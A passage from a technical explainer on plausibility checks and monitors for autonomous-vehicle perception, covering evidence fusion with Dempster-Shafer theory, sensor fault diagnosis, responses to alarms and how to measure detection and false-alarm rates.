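These are very good results, but choosing between two versions is easier than judging one. A vehicle has no second version of the street to compare, so it would need a fixed threshold. Internò and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate possible from impossible videos across all pairs. An impossible video had a 90 percent chance of scoring higher than a possible one on LikePhys and an 82 percent chance on IntPhys2.

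Neither benchmark contains driving scenes. Both consist of computer-generated videos, because nobody can film an impossible event. For the same reason, the method can detect little in a vehicle's camera images, which show only real events. The impossible car exists only in the object list, which one would have to turn back into a video before the method could check it. GEOPHYS also averages the features over the whole image, so a small, distant pedestrian would contribute very little. The method might be better suited to screening artificial driving videos before engineers use them to train or test perception software.

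The score measures smoothness, which usually but not always accompanies physical plausibility. A video played backwards traces the same path in reverse and gets the same score, even if it shows a broken glass reassembling itself. A real collision is abrupt and would probably raise the score. Internò and colleagues do not claim that the networks represent physics.

### When repeated anomalies change the rules

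An anomaly that keeps recurring may mean that a rule is wrong. Chen (2019), in *Augmenting anomaly detection for autonomous vehicles with symbolic rules*, tried this with a remote-controlled model car fitted with a camera, a lidar and an accelerometer. Coloured cones stood for the colours of a traffic light, and a set of rules listed the plausible changes from one colour to the next. The system logged an anomaly when a change was not on the list, and updated the rules after repeated anomalies.

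In the United States, a traffic light changes from red straight to green, while in Germany red and yellow light up together in between. A car with American rules would log an anomaly at nearly every German junction, and the right response is to add the new sequence to the rules. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that purely rule-based methods often struggle with previously unseen cases. Updating the rules in this way can reduce that weakness.

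But errors also recur. Suppose 100 vehicles each observe 300 complete changes from green through yellow to red per day, and the software misses the yellow phase once in 1,000 changes. The fleet then records 30 changes per day from green straight to red. A system that accepts a new sequence after ten sightings would adopt this error as a rule on the first day, and the check would no longer detect a missed yellow light.

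Counting occurrences cannot distinguish the German light from the missed yellow phase, since both recur. Evidence that does not come from the same software helps. The German traffic regulations describe the sequence with red and yellow together, and a second camera with different software would usually see the yellow phase that the first one missed. Even a correct addition to the rules should apply only where the evidence comes from, so the new sequence belongs in the rules for Germany but not Arizona.

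Learned detectors have the same problem, as with the hovering car at the steel bridge, but it is harder to see because they have no list of rules to inspect. Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues warn that large collections of real driving data contain unlabelled anomalies. Fertig and colleagues trained their encoder on tracks from tracking software, not human labels, so their detector treats any mistake the software makes regularly as normal.

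*Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) describes handling detected anomalies by retraining on them, after which they count as normal. This is an improvement for the mattress if people have labelled it correctly and the perception software learns to recognise it. But if a ghost appears under the same bridge every day, retraining would stop the anomaly detector from flagging it without correcting the error.

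Bogdoll also looked for failures by comparing two networks that had learned the same task in different ways. The networks disagreed most often in situations that seemed normal, which a detector for unusual scenes would not have flagged. Engineers therefore need to examine ordinary recordings as well as flagged ones before they decide what counts as normal.

Screening the training data with the plausibility rules would remove the bridge ghost, but only if the hard rules do not change automatically. Traffic-light sequences are conventions, so enough independent sightings of a new sequence can justify adding it to the rules. But cars cannot float, so if the software reports a floating car a thousand times, someone should look for the fault in the software.

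## Combining the verdicts and deciding what the vehicle does

Plausibility checks can disagree about the same object. Its size and speed may be plausible even though it is somewhere the map shows no road, and one radar may detect it while another does not. The vehicle still has to decide whether to brake, so it needs a way to combine the verdicts and a response that does little harm if the combined verdict is wrong.

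### From single checks to belief in an object

Geissler and colleagues use Dempster-Shafer theory to divide a total of 1 among three statements: the object exists, it does not exist, or the evidence leaves the question open. The three shares are called masses. An ordinary probability of 0.5 can mean either that strong evidence points both ways or that there is no evidence at all, and the third mass distinguishes these cases.

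For each sensor, the method computes two numbers between 0 and 1. The number s measures how well placed the sensor is to judge the object, and q measures how well the reported object fits expectations. The masses are

exists = s · q

does not exist = s · (1 − q)

unknown = 1 − s

Each number is the product of three factors. A failed check lowers either s or q, which determines where the lost belief goes:

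| Check | Passed in full if | A failure adds to |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the sensor | The sensor detects objects reliably in general | Unknown |
| Field of view | Some part of the object is where the sensor can measure | Unknown |
| Line of sight | No other reported object hides it | Unknown |
| Track score | The sensor keeps detecting the object | Does not exist |
| Map | The object is on the road | Does not exist |
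| Limits | It is at most 3 m above the road, 5 m wide, 25 m long and 5 m tall, and no faster than 80 m/s | Does not exist |

A radar that reports a car far beyond its normal range is a poor witness, but that is no evidence that the road is empty there. Take a sensor with a trust factor of 0.9 and a track with a score factor of 0.99. A car 45 metres beyond the radar's 90-metre range gets a factor of 0.37 for the field of view, and a car 3.5 metres from the nearest road gets the same factor for the map. If each car passes all the other checks, the masses are:

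| | Exists | Does not exist | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car beyond the radar's range | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Car beside the road | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The map check is stricter than the knowledge behind it justifies. A pedestrian standing on a lawn 3.5 metres from the road gets the same masses as the second car, although a person could plausibly stand there. The limits, by contrast, are so loose that an object reported three metres above the road passes without any deduction.

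Two more checks follow once the sensors' verdicts have been merged. If no sensor currently detects an object and the tracker is only extrapolating its path, the first check assigns any increase in belief that the object exists to "unknown" instead. If an object is less than 2 metres long and wide but moves faster than 20 m/s, the second moves all belief in its existence to "unknown". A "pedestrian" at 25 m/s is therefore treated as uncertain rather than nonexistent, which is sensible because it may be a motorcyclist partly hidden by a parked van.

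A missed detection also counts as evidence, but only if the sensor should have detected the object. A sensor with a trust factor of 0.9 that misses an object in plain view contributes masses of 0, 0.9 and 0.1. A sensor that could not have detected the object assigns all its mass to "unknown" and does not affect the result.

### Two sensors that disagree

Dempster's rule merges two sensors' verdicts by multiplying every mass of one sensor by every mass of the other. Suppose that the first sensor has masses of 0.7 for "exists", 0.1 for "does not exist" and 0.2 for "unknown", and the second has 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2:

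| | Second: exists (0.2) | Second: does not exist (0.6) | Second: unknown (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: exists (0.7)** | exists, 0.14 | conflict, 0.42 | exists, 0.14 |
| **First: does not exist (0.1)** | conflict, 0.02 | does not exist, 0.06 | does not exist, 0.02 |
| **First: unknown (0.2)** | exists, 0.04 | does not exist, 0.12 | unknown, 0.04 |

Where one sensor is undecided, the other sensor's verdict stands. The cells add up to 0.32 for "exists", 0.20 for "does not exist", 0.04 for "unknown" and 0.44 for conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, so that the masses again add up to 1:

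exists = 0.32 / 0.56 ≈ 0.57

does not exist = 0.20 / 0.56 ≈ 0.36

unknown = 0.04 / 0.56 ≈ 0.07

*Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (2016) explains the two bounds that follow from such masses. The lower bound, called belief, is the mass that directly supports a statement, here 0.57. The upper bound, called plausibility, also includes the undecided mass, here 0.57 + 0.07 = 0.64. Plausibility in this technical sense is all the mass that does not count against the statement. An object with no evidence for or against it therefore has a plausibility of 1, even if it is a car floating above the road. In the everyday sense, that car is implausible because it conflicts with what we know about cars.

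Geissler and colleagues turn the masses into an existence probability by adding half of the undecided part to the belief. In the example, this gives about 0.61, halfway between the two bounds.

One weakness of the rule is that it assumes the sources are independent, as *DBF* (2022) notes in applying the theory to object detectors. If the second sensor assigns the same masses as the first (0.7, 0.1 and 0.2), the combined belief rises to 0.90. That is reasonable for a camera and a radar that reach the same verdict separately, but not for two cameras whose networks learned from the same images and make the same mistakes.

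The other weakness is that the result no longer shows how much the sensors disagreed. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a famous example, adapted here to traffic. One sensor assigns a mass of 0.99 to "car" and 0.01 to "traffic sign", while another assigns 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "traffic sign". The rule gives "traffic sign" a mass of 1 because it is the only class supported by both sensors, even though each assigned it only 0.01. The discarded conflict was 0.9999. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, surveys other rules that treat conflict differently. Whichever rule engineers choose, the system should keep the conflict as a separate warning, because a conflict of 0.44, for example, is a reason to look again whatever the final probability.

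### Finding a faulty sensor

Geissler and colleagues also used these verdicts to find sensors that are permanently at fault. They deliberately added faults to simulated roadside sensors and looked for changes in three quantities. One is the average existence probability at each place on the road. Another is each sensor's miss ratio:

miss ratio = misses / (misses + observations)

The third quantity is the share of a sensor's observations that are unexpected because the object lies outside the area where the sensor should be able to measure. They averaged each quantity over five-second intervals and diagnosed a fault if the quantity's 95 percent confidence interval did not overlap the one for fault-free operation.

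The first scenario was a four-lane motorway with 12 radars placed 50 metres apart. The second was a city junction in the CARLA simulator, where two lidars on opposite corners observed cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians for 370 seconds.

| Fault | Existence probability | Miss ratio | Unexpected observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar 5 points a few degrees off | Lower nearby | Higher for radar 5 | Fewer for radar 5 |
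| Radar 5 accepts new tracks too easily | Lower nearby | Higher for radars 4 and 6 | No clear change |
| Mud covers part of lidar 1 | Lower in the middle of the junction | Higher for lidar 1 | Not part of the reported pattern |

When radar 5 accepted tracks too easily, it reported many ghosts. The neighbouring radars could not confirm them, so these working radars appeared to be missing objects. Replacing the sensor with the highest miss ratio would therefore have meant replacing a working radar.

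The same ambiguity affects the junction. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the miss ratio can identify the dirty lidar even with only two sensors. But if lidar 2 had been reporting ghosts, the miss ratio of lidar 1 would also have risen. A third sensor with the same view would help show which lidar was faulty. All the results also come from simulations with one fault at a time, and the mud was noticeable only if it covered a large enough angle.

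Roadside sensors send their object lists to vehicles by radio, and vehicles can also send messages to each other. Plausibility checks on these messages guard against both faulty senders and deliberate lies. According to Geissler and colleagues, a typical safety message contains the sender's position, speed, acceleration and size, so a receiver can test it in much the same way as a track. The receiver can check that two vehicles do not overlap and that a claimed curve does not require more grip than tyres have. It can also check that the sender's claimed position is within radio range. The receiver's own sensors can confirm a sender in plain view, but the messages are most useful for vehicles those sensors cannot see, such as those around a corner. A false message that describes an ordinary car driving around that corner at an ordinary speed will pass all of these checks.

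### Objects that are missing from the list

A check on the object list can't detect an object that the software has missed, like the mattress on the motorway, because that object isn't on the list. Even an empty list passes every rule of the form "each reported car must touch the road". Finding a missed object requires evidence from outside the list, such as an unexplained lidar shadow.

One source of such evidence is an occupancy grid, a map of the vehicle's surroundings divided into small cells. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, use cells of 50 by 50 centimetres. They remove the lidar points that belong to the ground or to things the vehicle can pass under. Each remaining point raises the probability that something occupies its cell. The monitor then compares the grid with the object list in both directions:

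- If a cell is occupied with a probability above 0.8 and no reported object covers it, the software has probably missed something.
- If no cell under a reported object is occupied with a probability of at least 0.8, the object is probably a ghost.

The grid shows that a cell is occupied without classifying the object in it, so it can reveal objects that the detector was not trained to detect. But it needs lidar points, and filtering out the ground may also remove the points from a flat object such as a mattress.

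Buerkle and colleagues studied missed objects in earlier work and here tested the monitor on wrong positions and speeds. In a scene with pedestrians, the grid revealed more than 90 percent of the errors in which the software placed an object at least 0.7 metres too far away. The monitor's motion checks could not detect such an error if it was constant, because a track that is always 0.7 metres off moves as smoothly as a correct one. The motion checks were better at detecting sudden errors and could also test speeds, which the grid cannot. The grid is less reliable when the software places an object too close, but that error mostly makes the vehicle more cautious.

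#### Diagnostic graphs

A disagreement between sensors can also reveal a missed object. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) organise such disagreements in a diagnostic graph. Some nodes represent possible faults, such as "the camera has missed or invented an object", and others represent tests. Lines connect each test to the faults that could make it fail.

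They applied the method to Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, in a simulator. The software produces four object lists, one each from lidar, camera and radar and one that fuses them, which makes six pairs. For each pair, three separate tests compare the number, positions and classes of the objects in the area that both cover, for a total of 18 tests. The number of objects can be right even when the list is wrong, for example when the camera misses a pedestrian but also reports a ghost. The position test may then catch the error if the ghost is at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

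A single failed test shows that one of two lists is wrong, but not which. If the camera's list disagrees with the other three and those agree with one another, one fault in the camera explains all the failures, while explaining them by faults in the other lists would take three. One version of the method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the results. Another looks for the most probable set, based on learned estimates of how often each fault occurs and how reliable each test is.

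The probabilistic version correctly classified 93.3 percent of the possible faults as present or absent. The figure is high partly because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. It found about 67 percent of the faults that did occur, and 85 percent of the faults it reported were real. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was a better way to detect whether anything was wrong. This simple rule was right in 89 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for the probabilistic version. The rule is therefore enough for a vehicle that only has to drive more carefully when something is wrong, but excluding a faulty sensor requires the graph.

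Antonante and colleagues also tested a scene in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But the deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. Neither the camera nor the lidar reported it, so their outputs no longer conflicted and the alarm stopped. The alarm returned only when the radar detected the deer again.

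A vehicle that responded only to the current verdict might have accelerated in between. The alarm should continue until something explains why the object is gone, and Antonante and colleagues suggest a similar test. In ten runs with different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision. The monitor only diagnoses faults, and the vehicle's designers choose the response.

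#### Asking where a missed object would matter

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use the planner rather than the sensors to decide where to check. Their method places a hypothetical object at many points on the road and tests whether the planner would act differently. If it would, the vehicle checks that part of the camera image more closely, even though the software has reported nothing there.

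Their main planner keeps the car's speed, slows down if an object requires braking of at least 1 m/s², or brakes hard if it requires at least 3.5 m/s². A car at 15 m/s needs to brake at 3.5 m/s² to stop within 32 metres. If it is already slowing for a stationary car farther ahead, only another stationary object within those 32 metres would change its action. If it is keeping its speed, it must check its lane up to the planner's limit of 80 metres. If it is already braking hard, no other object can change its action.

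The method works in rounds:

1. A detector examines a small, coarse version of the whole image, and the planner chooses an action.
2. The method finds the places where an unseen object would change this action, and the reported objects on which the action depends.
3. The detector examines those parts of the image again at a higher resolution, and the planner chooses again.
4. This repeats until there is nothing new to examine.

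Rechecking the reported objects matters because a ghost object may be the vehicle's only reason to brake. If the recheck removes the ghost, the vehicle's action changes, and so do the places where a missed object would matter.

Pham Cong and colleagues proved that the result is exactly the action the vehicle would take after examining the whole image at the higher resolution. The proof requires that the detector find the same objects in a section as in the whole image, and that the sections cover all the places that matter. Real images meet these conditions only approximately. The proof also requires a suitable planner, such as one that brakes according to the single most urgent object. Testing objects one at a time would miss any that change the action only in combination.

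On three driving datasets, the method chose the same action as the full examination in 97.5 to 98.7 percent of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. It found 41, 51 and 75 percent of the objects that required braking but were missed by the coarse detection. In simulated drives, 0.4 percent of runs with the method ended in a preventable collision, compared with 1.5 percent with the coarse detection alone.

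The method chooses where to look, but it still relies on the detector to recognise what is there. It found only 24 to 45 percent of the pedestrians and cyclists that the coarse detection had missed. If the detector cannot recognise a deer at any resolution, looking more closely will not help, but an occupancy grid might still reveal it.

### What to do after an alarm

*Deleting the object* is the simplest response to an implausible detection, and the most dangerous. Suppose hitting a real object is 1,000 times as bad as braking for one that doesn't exist. If p is the probability that the object exists, deleting it is better only if 1,000 · p < 1 − p, which means p must be below about 0.001. The object in the worked example had an existence probability of 0.61, far above that threshold.

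A failed check rarely brings p so low, especially if the object is real but strange. A detector that was never trained on an object's class may miss it, and the miss counts as evidence against the object in the merged verdict. Under the formulas of Geissler and colleagues, a strong detection with masses of 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10 drops to an existence probability just under 0.5 if one equally trusted sensor misses the object. The stranger the object, the more sensors are likely to miss it, so a system that deletes unsupported objects will tend to delete the most unfamiliar ones.

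*Lowering the existence probability* keeps the object in the list, but it helps only if the planner uses that probability. Many planners either ignore an object or treat it as certain to exist. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) presents a planner that reacts in proportion to the probability and always keeps a safe evasive manoeuvre available.

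This gives the vehicle time for further measurements. Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s when a doubtful object appears 50 metres ahead. If the car brakes immediately, it needs a deceleration of 2.25 m/s² to stop in time. If braking is limited to 7 m/s², it can wait until it is 16 metres from the object, about 2.3 seconds later. At ten frames per second, the sensors can measure the object's apparent location 22 more times before then. Braking gently in the meantime allows more measurements and does little harm if the object turns out to be a ghost.

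*Keeping the object and driving cautiously* suits cases where the check casts doubt on one of the object's properties but not on its existence. Buerkle and colleagues suggest that the planner assume the worst about the doubtful value. If the speed of a car ahead is implausible, for example, the vehicle can keep enough distance to stop in case the car is standing still. Doing this for every perception error would make the vehicle too cautious, because such errors are frequent and most do not matter.

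Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore trigger a safety manoeuvre only if the error makes the current plan more dangerous. In one of their examples, a radar detects an obstacle that the camera misses, and the fusion software discards the radar detection as false. Their method builds an alternative scene that contains the obstacle and predicts how traffic could develop in both versions. It then calculates

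risk = Pr( B > θ | A ≤ θ )

where A is the danger in the reported scene, B the danger in the alternative scene and θ the limit of acceptable danger. The formula gives the probability that the plan is unsafe in the alternative scene when it looks safe in the reported one. If the missing obstacle is in a lane that the vehicle will not enter, the risk is small and the vehicle drives on. On 100 simulated perception failures, the method's combined score for missed and false alarms was twice that of the best alternative. It depends on at least one part of the perception software having detected the obstacle.

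*Switching to a simpler system* makes sense when the fault affects the neural networks as a whole, and *stopping* is the last resort. The safety of a stop depends on where the vehicle stops, and hard braking endangers the traffic behind. *AUTOAGENTO* (2026) describes a system that looks for alternatives before stopping. It corrects the object list by comparing camera and lidar, then tests the planned path against written rules about collisions, lanes and progress. If no path passes, a language model that can process images selects another manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, passing the obstacle or reversing, and the system tests the new path against the same rules.

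In simulated drives, this almost eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. Part of the gain probably came from extra detectors for pedestrians and stationary obstacles, which the researchers trained for these tests. In some runs no manoeuvre satisfied the rules, so the car avoided the collision but remained stuck.

#### How an anomaly changes the response

An anomaly detector that examines the sensor data around a reported object can show whether the object is likely to be a ghost or something real that the software has misunderstood:

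| Plausibility check | Anomaly detector | Possible explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Normal | An ordinary object | Drive on as planned |
| Passed | Anomalous | A rare but real object | Keep it, distrust its predicted path and leave more room |
| Failed | Normal | An error in a familiar scene | Doubt the property that the rule concerns, and look for support in the raw data |
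| Failed | Anomalous | A real object that the software describes wrongly | Keep it as an obstacle of unknown class and slow down |

Deletion would do the most harm in the case in the last row. If the software reports a person lying on the road as a car 40 centimetres tall, the size check will rightly reject the car. But the unfamiliar shape in the image suggests that something is there, so the vehicle should discard the "car" label and still treat the object as an obstacle.

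In the formulas of Geissler and colleagues, one could express this by lowering the trust factor of a sensor whose view is anomalous, which weakens its evidence both for and against an object. In the worked example, the second sensor's evidence was mostly against the object, with masses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Halving that sensor's trust factor changes the masses to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the combined existence probability rises from 0.61 to 0.73. An anomaly alarm can therefore make an object more credible, because the sensor with evidence against the object may be misinterpreting an unfamiliar scene.

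### Two monitors in a test vehicle

In the Connected Dependability Cage, Aslam and colleagues give each kind of alarm its own monitor and response. The function monitor can exclude a neural network whose output conflicts with the others', and the anomaly monitor is meant to switch the vehicle to a simpler perception method. If neither response is enough, the car can stop, and a human operator in a control centre can take over.

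The function monitor compares only objects in a zone around the vehicle, to avoid constant alarms about distant objects. The zone's size and shape depend on the vehicle's speed, steering angle and braking distance. Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, where the obstacle on the road was a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera's network classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar's network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

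Stopping was the right response, although there was no truck. If the system had accepted the lidar network's output and deleted the truck detection, the car might have driven into a real box. A vote could not have settled the disagreement between only two networks.

In the test of the anomaly monitor, a person lay down on the road. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, the car stopped, and the system recorded the scene. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the network with this recording, it recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or triggered an emergency stop. The planner then had to avoid the person as part of normal driving. They do not report how the car behaved towards the person after the retraining.

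Each monitor has been tested separately, but the switch to the simpler perception method has not yet been tested. That method groups lidar points that are close together and applies fixed size limits, fitting rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. A person lying down may fit neither shape, so the method also needs a category for solid objects that match none of its shapes. Without one, it could discard the object that triggered the switch.

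## Testing whether a check works

Demonstrations like those by Aslam and colleagues show that a check can work. Engineers need many scenes for which they know the correct answer to measure how often the check catches errors and how often it rejects something real.

A check for sideways motion, which would have flagged the towed pickup in Phoenix, might raise an alarm when a car's sideways speed exceeds 1.5 m/s.

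### Building the test set

Engineers should first write down which errors the check has to catch and how quickly. For the sideways check, they might require an alarm within half a second when the heading is wrong by at least 20 degrees for a car that is within 50 metres and moving faster than 5 m/s.

This statement also determines what the check does not have to catch. AUTOSAR is a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software. Its *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024) describes plausibility checks in general as suitable for detecting wrong values, but usually not wrong timing. An object list that arrives half a second late can contain plausible headings, so another monitor has to catch the delay.

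The most useful test errors are those the perception software makes by itself. To collect them, engineers run the software on labelled recordings and save every case where the output differs from the labels. *TRIM*, the monitor that tracks a network's internal values over several frames, uses such errors. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses at least one road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. In the test recordings, 918 of 6,019 frames were errors. An object reported more than 3 metres from its true position also counts as missed, so testing a check for misplaced boxes would require finer labels.

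Recordings contain few errors of any one kind, so engineers also inject artificial ones, as Geissler and colleagues did with faulty sensors. For the sideways check, they could rotate headings by 5, 10, 20 and 40 degrees, for a single frame or for two seconds. The small rotations show where detection begins to fail. Rotating the heading before the tracker smooths it is better, because the test then includes the effect of smoothing.

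The test set also needs rare but real objects that must pass. For the sideways check, these include towed vehicles and cars skidding on ice. Tests of other rules need runners, cars on a transporter and people lying on the road. If the rule is soft, an object passes when the vehicle keeps it, even though the check lowers the vehicle's trust in it. These objects need a separate result, because twenty of them would barely affect an average over a million ordinary detections.

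### Detection rate, false alarm rate, precision and delay

"False positive" is a confusing term here because both the detector and the check can produce one. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses capital letters for the detector's errors (FP, FN) and small letters for the monitor's (fp, fn). It is simpler to call the check's own mistakes false alarms and missed errors. Three of the four basic measures are then ratios:

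detection rate = errors that trigger an alarm / all errors

false alarm rate = correct outputs that trigger an alarm / all correct outputs

precision = alarms caused by an error / all alarms

Detection rate is also called recall. The fourth measure, delay, is the time from the start of an error to the alarm. An error that never triggers an alarm has no delay, so a check that catches only the obvious errors can look fast. Engineers should therefore report the detection rate along with both the average and the longest delays.

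Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of whether a check works. On *TRIM*'s test frames, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 85 percent of the time. A high detection rate can be just as uninformative. In the same comparison, a simple monitor that relied on the detector's highest confidence value found 98 percent of the error frames but also raised an alarm on 99 percent of the correct ones.

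### Choosing the threshold on separate data

A lower threshold catches more errors and causes more false alarms. If engineers choose the threshold that works best on the test data, the result will overstate how well the check works, because they have fitted the check to chance features of those recordings. They need one set of recordings for choosing the threshold and another for the final test. A check that learns from data needs a third set for training.

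The sets used for training, choosing settings and testing must come from different drives. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a random split would put near copies of the same scene into every set. *TRIM* keeps each scene within one set, with 560 scenes for training, 140 for choosing settings and 150 for testing. The probability that an error frame scores higher than a correct one was 0.736 on the scenes used for choosing settings and 0.704 on the test scenes, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

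The test also shows what each increase in the detection rate costs. The precision in this table follows from the published rates and the number of error frames:

| Error frames detected | Correct frames with a false alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Raising an alarm in every frame would give a precision of 15 percent, so at its highest detection rate the monitor is only slightly better than that. Missed objects are especially hard to detect, and a plausibility check for a narrower type of error should do better.

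Even these figures are somewhat optimistic for a vehicle, because their thresholds come from the test frames, and a vehicle needs a threshold fixed in advance. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the same monitor detected an average of 66 percent of the error frames over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

### A million checks an hour

A false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds low. But if a vehicle tracks 30 objects at 10 frames per second, it performs

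30 · 10 · 3,600 = 1,080,000 checks per hour

and almost all of them concern correct outputs. The check therefore raises about 108 false alarms per hour, or one every 33 seconds. Ten different rules with the same rate could raise more than 1,000.

Whether an alarm deserves a response depends on how common the errors are. Suppose the check catches 90 percent of them:

| Share of outputs with an error | Errors per hour | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
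|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,080 | 972 | 108 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 108 | 97 | 108 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 108 | 8% |

The check is the same in every row. If half of the test set were errors, the check's precision would be above 99.9 percent, but this figure would not hold on the road. Engineers can reuse the detection rate and the false alarm rate from a balanced test set if the examples are realistic, but they have to recalculate the precision with the error rate they expect in traffic.

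Showing that a check has a low false alarm rate also takes many hours of driving. If a check raises no false alarms in T hours, and false alarms occur independently of one another, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/T per hour. To show that it is below one in 100 hours, they need 300 hours without a false alarm. The nuScenes recordings last about 5.6 hours, so a check that raises no false alarms on any of them could still average about one every two hours. Similarly, if a check catches all 20 of 20 injected errors, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that its true detection rate is above about 86 percent.

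### Why several failures in a row help less than expected

If failures were independent, requiring three failures in a row would reduce false alarms from 108 per hour to about one every hundred years of continuous driving.

But false failures tend to come in runs, as they do in movement checks, because a cause such as a wrong estimate of the road's slope often lasts for many frames. Suppose that after each false failure, the next frame also fails with a probability of 0.8. The 108 failures per hour then come in about 22 runs with an average length of five frames. A run reaches a third frame with a probability of 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64, which leaves 14 false alarms per hour:

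| Failures required in a row | False alarms per hour | Added delay | Distance travelled at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | none | 0 m |
| 3 | 14 | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| 5 | 9 | 0.4 s | 8 m |
| 10 | 3 | 0.9 s | 18 m |

Waiting also makes the check miss every error shorter than the required run. AUTOSAR describes a more flexible filter, a counter that rises with each failure, falls with each success and triggers a response when it reaches a chosen level. This filter can catch an error interrupted by a few good frames, but it does not make the failures independent either. Engineers should therefore measure how long false failures last in recorded drives instead of multiplying probabilities.

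### Measuring the effect on driving

Catching more errors does not necessarily make the vehicle safer. Kaul and colleagues point out that standard scores for detectors and trackers treat all errors equally, although a ghost object in the vehicle's lane calls for a very different response from one behind a hedge. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* therefore evaluates its monitor both on all missed objects and on only those misses that lead to a collision. Ideally, the monitor would intervene only when a miss would lead to a collision, because every needless intervention makes the perception software less available.

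In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend evaluating a monitor inside the system it protects. In a simulator, engineers can run the same drive with and without the check and compare the outcomes using the survey's three measures. Safety gain is the danger the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability loss is the useful operation lost because of the monitor.

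Suppose 20 of 1,000 simulated drives end in a collision without the check and 8 with it, a net reduction of 12. If 2 of the 8 are new, because the car braked for a false alarm and another car ran into it, the check prevented 14 collisions and caused 2. Engineers need to know both numbers, since they can reduce the new collisions by choosing a gentler response. They can find such collisions only if the simulation includes traffic behind the car. They should also count the drives in which the car braked or stopped needlessly without a collision.

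In one simulated example from the survey, monitors on a taxiing aircraft prevented every case in which a neural network would have steered it off the runway. A monitor that never let the aircraft move would have done the same, so an evaluation also needs to measure how often the monitors intervene unnecessarily.

Recorded drives can't replace this kind of test. In a recording, the car does not react to the check, so the recording can't show what would have happened if the check had made the car brake. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which simulation revealed several safety violations that tests on stored data had missed. Simulated sensor data differ from real data, however, so the detection and false alarm rates should be measured on real recordings wherever possible. The delay should be measured on the vehicle's own computer with all the other software running.

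### Tests that flatter the check

The easiest way to get a good result is to test a check on errors made by breaking its own rule. Vivekanandan and colleagues, for example, tested their ground-contact rule partly on boxes that they had lifted off the ground. Such a test shows that the code works, but not that the rule is useful. If only 2 percent of a detector's real errors are floating boxes, a perfect check for floating boxes will catch only 2 percent of the errors. It helps if the people who create the test errors do not know the rules.

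Leaving plausible anomalies out of a test set makes strict rules look better than they are. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 people walking and 100 "pedestrians" with an injected speed of 20 m/s. Pedestrian speed limits of 3 m/s and 14 m/s would both catch all 100 errors without a false alarm. If the engineers added 50 people running at 7 m/s, the lower limit would dangerously reject all of them, while the higher limit would reject none.

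*Averaging over classes and distances* can hide the worst results. If a check catches 95 percent of 900 errors on cars and 30 percent of 100 errors on pedestrians, its overall detection rate is 88.5 percent. The same can happen with distance, since errors are usually much more common at some distances than at others. But each separate result must be based on enough examples. Dividing the 100 pedestrian errors into five distance ranges leaves about 20 in each, too few for a precise detection rate.

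Counting frames instead of errors gives long errors too much weight. A ghost that lasts 19 seconds fills 190 frames at ten frames per second. A check that flags this ghost in every frame but misses 100 ghosts that last one frame each has caught 66 percent of the bad frames but only 1 percent of the ghosts. Both percentages are correct, but the first measures how much of the time the vehicle had a warning, and the second measures how many separate mistakes the check noticed.

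All of these tests concern accidental errors, and someone who deliberately deceives the vehicle can keep the false object within every known rule.

### No common benchmark

Results from different publications are seldom comparable because researchers choose test data and measures to suit their own applications, as Ferreira and colleagues found in 2024. They listed a unified benchmark among the field's open problems. Many of the test sets they describe come from image classification. A common method merges two collections of pictures with different classes and treats the second as unfamiliar. A detector can then score well by recognising which camera took a picture rather than what the picture shows, as Runwal and colleagues found with damaged roads.

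Researchers also disagree about what a monitor should detect. Some count an alarm as correct if the input was unusual, and others only if the perception software made an error. The same images can be labelled either way, so one monitor can get two very different scores on them. Ferreira and colleagues favour counting errors, which is also the right choice for a plausibility check.

Work from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to have filled the gap. Fertig and colleagues had to create their own track errors, and *TRIM* derives its labels from nuScenes using its own definition of a miss. The closest thing to a shared tool may be the criticality rating by Kaul and colleagues, which works with standard datasets. It evaluates perception software rather than checks, but engineers could use it to see whether a check catches the errors that matter.

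### What the safety standards ask for

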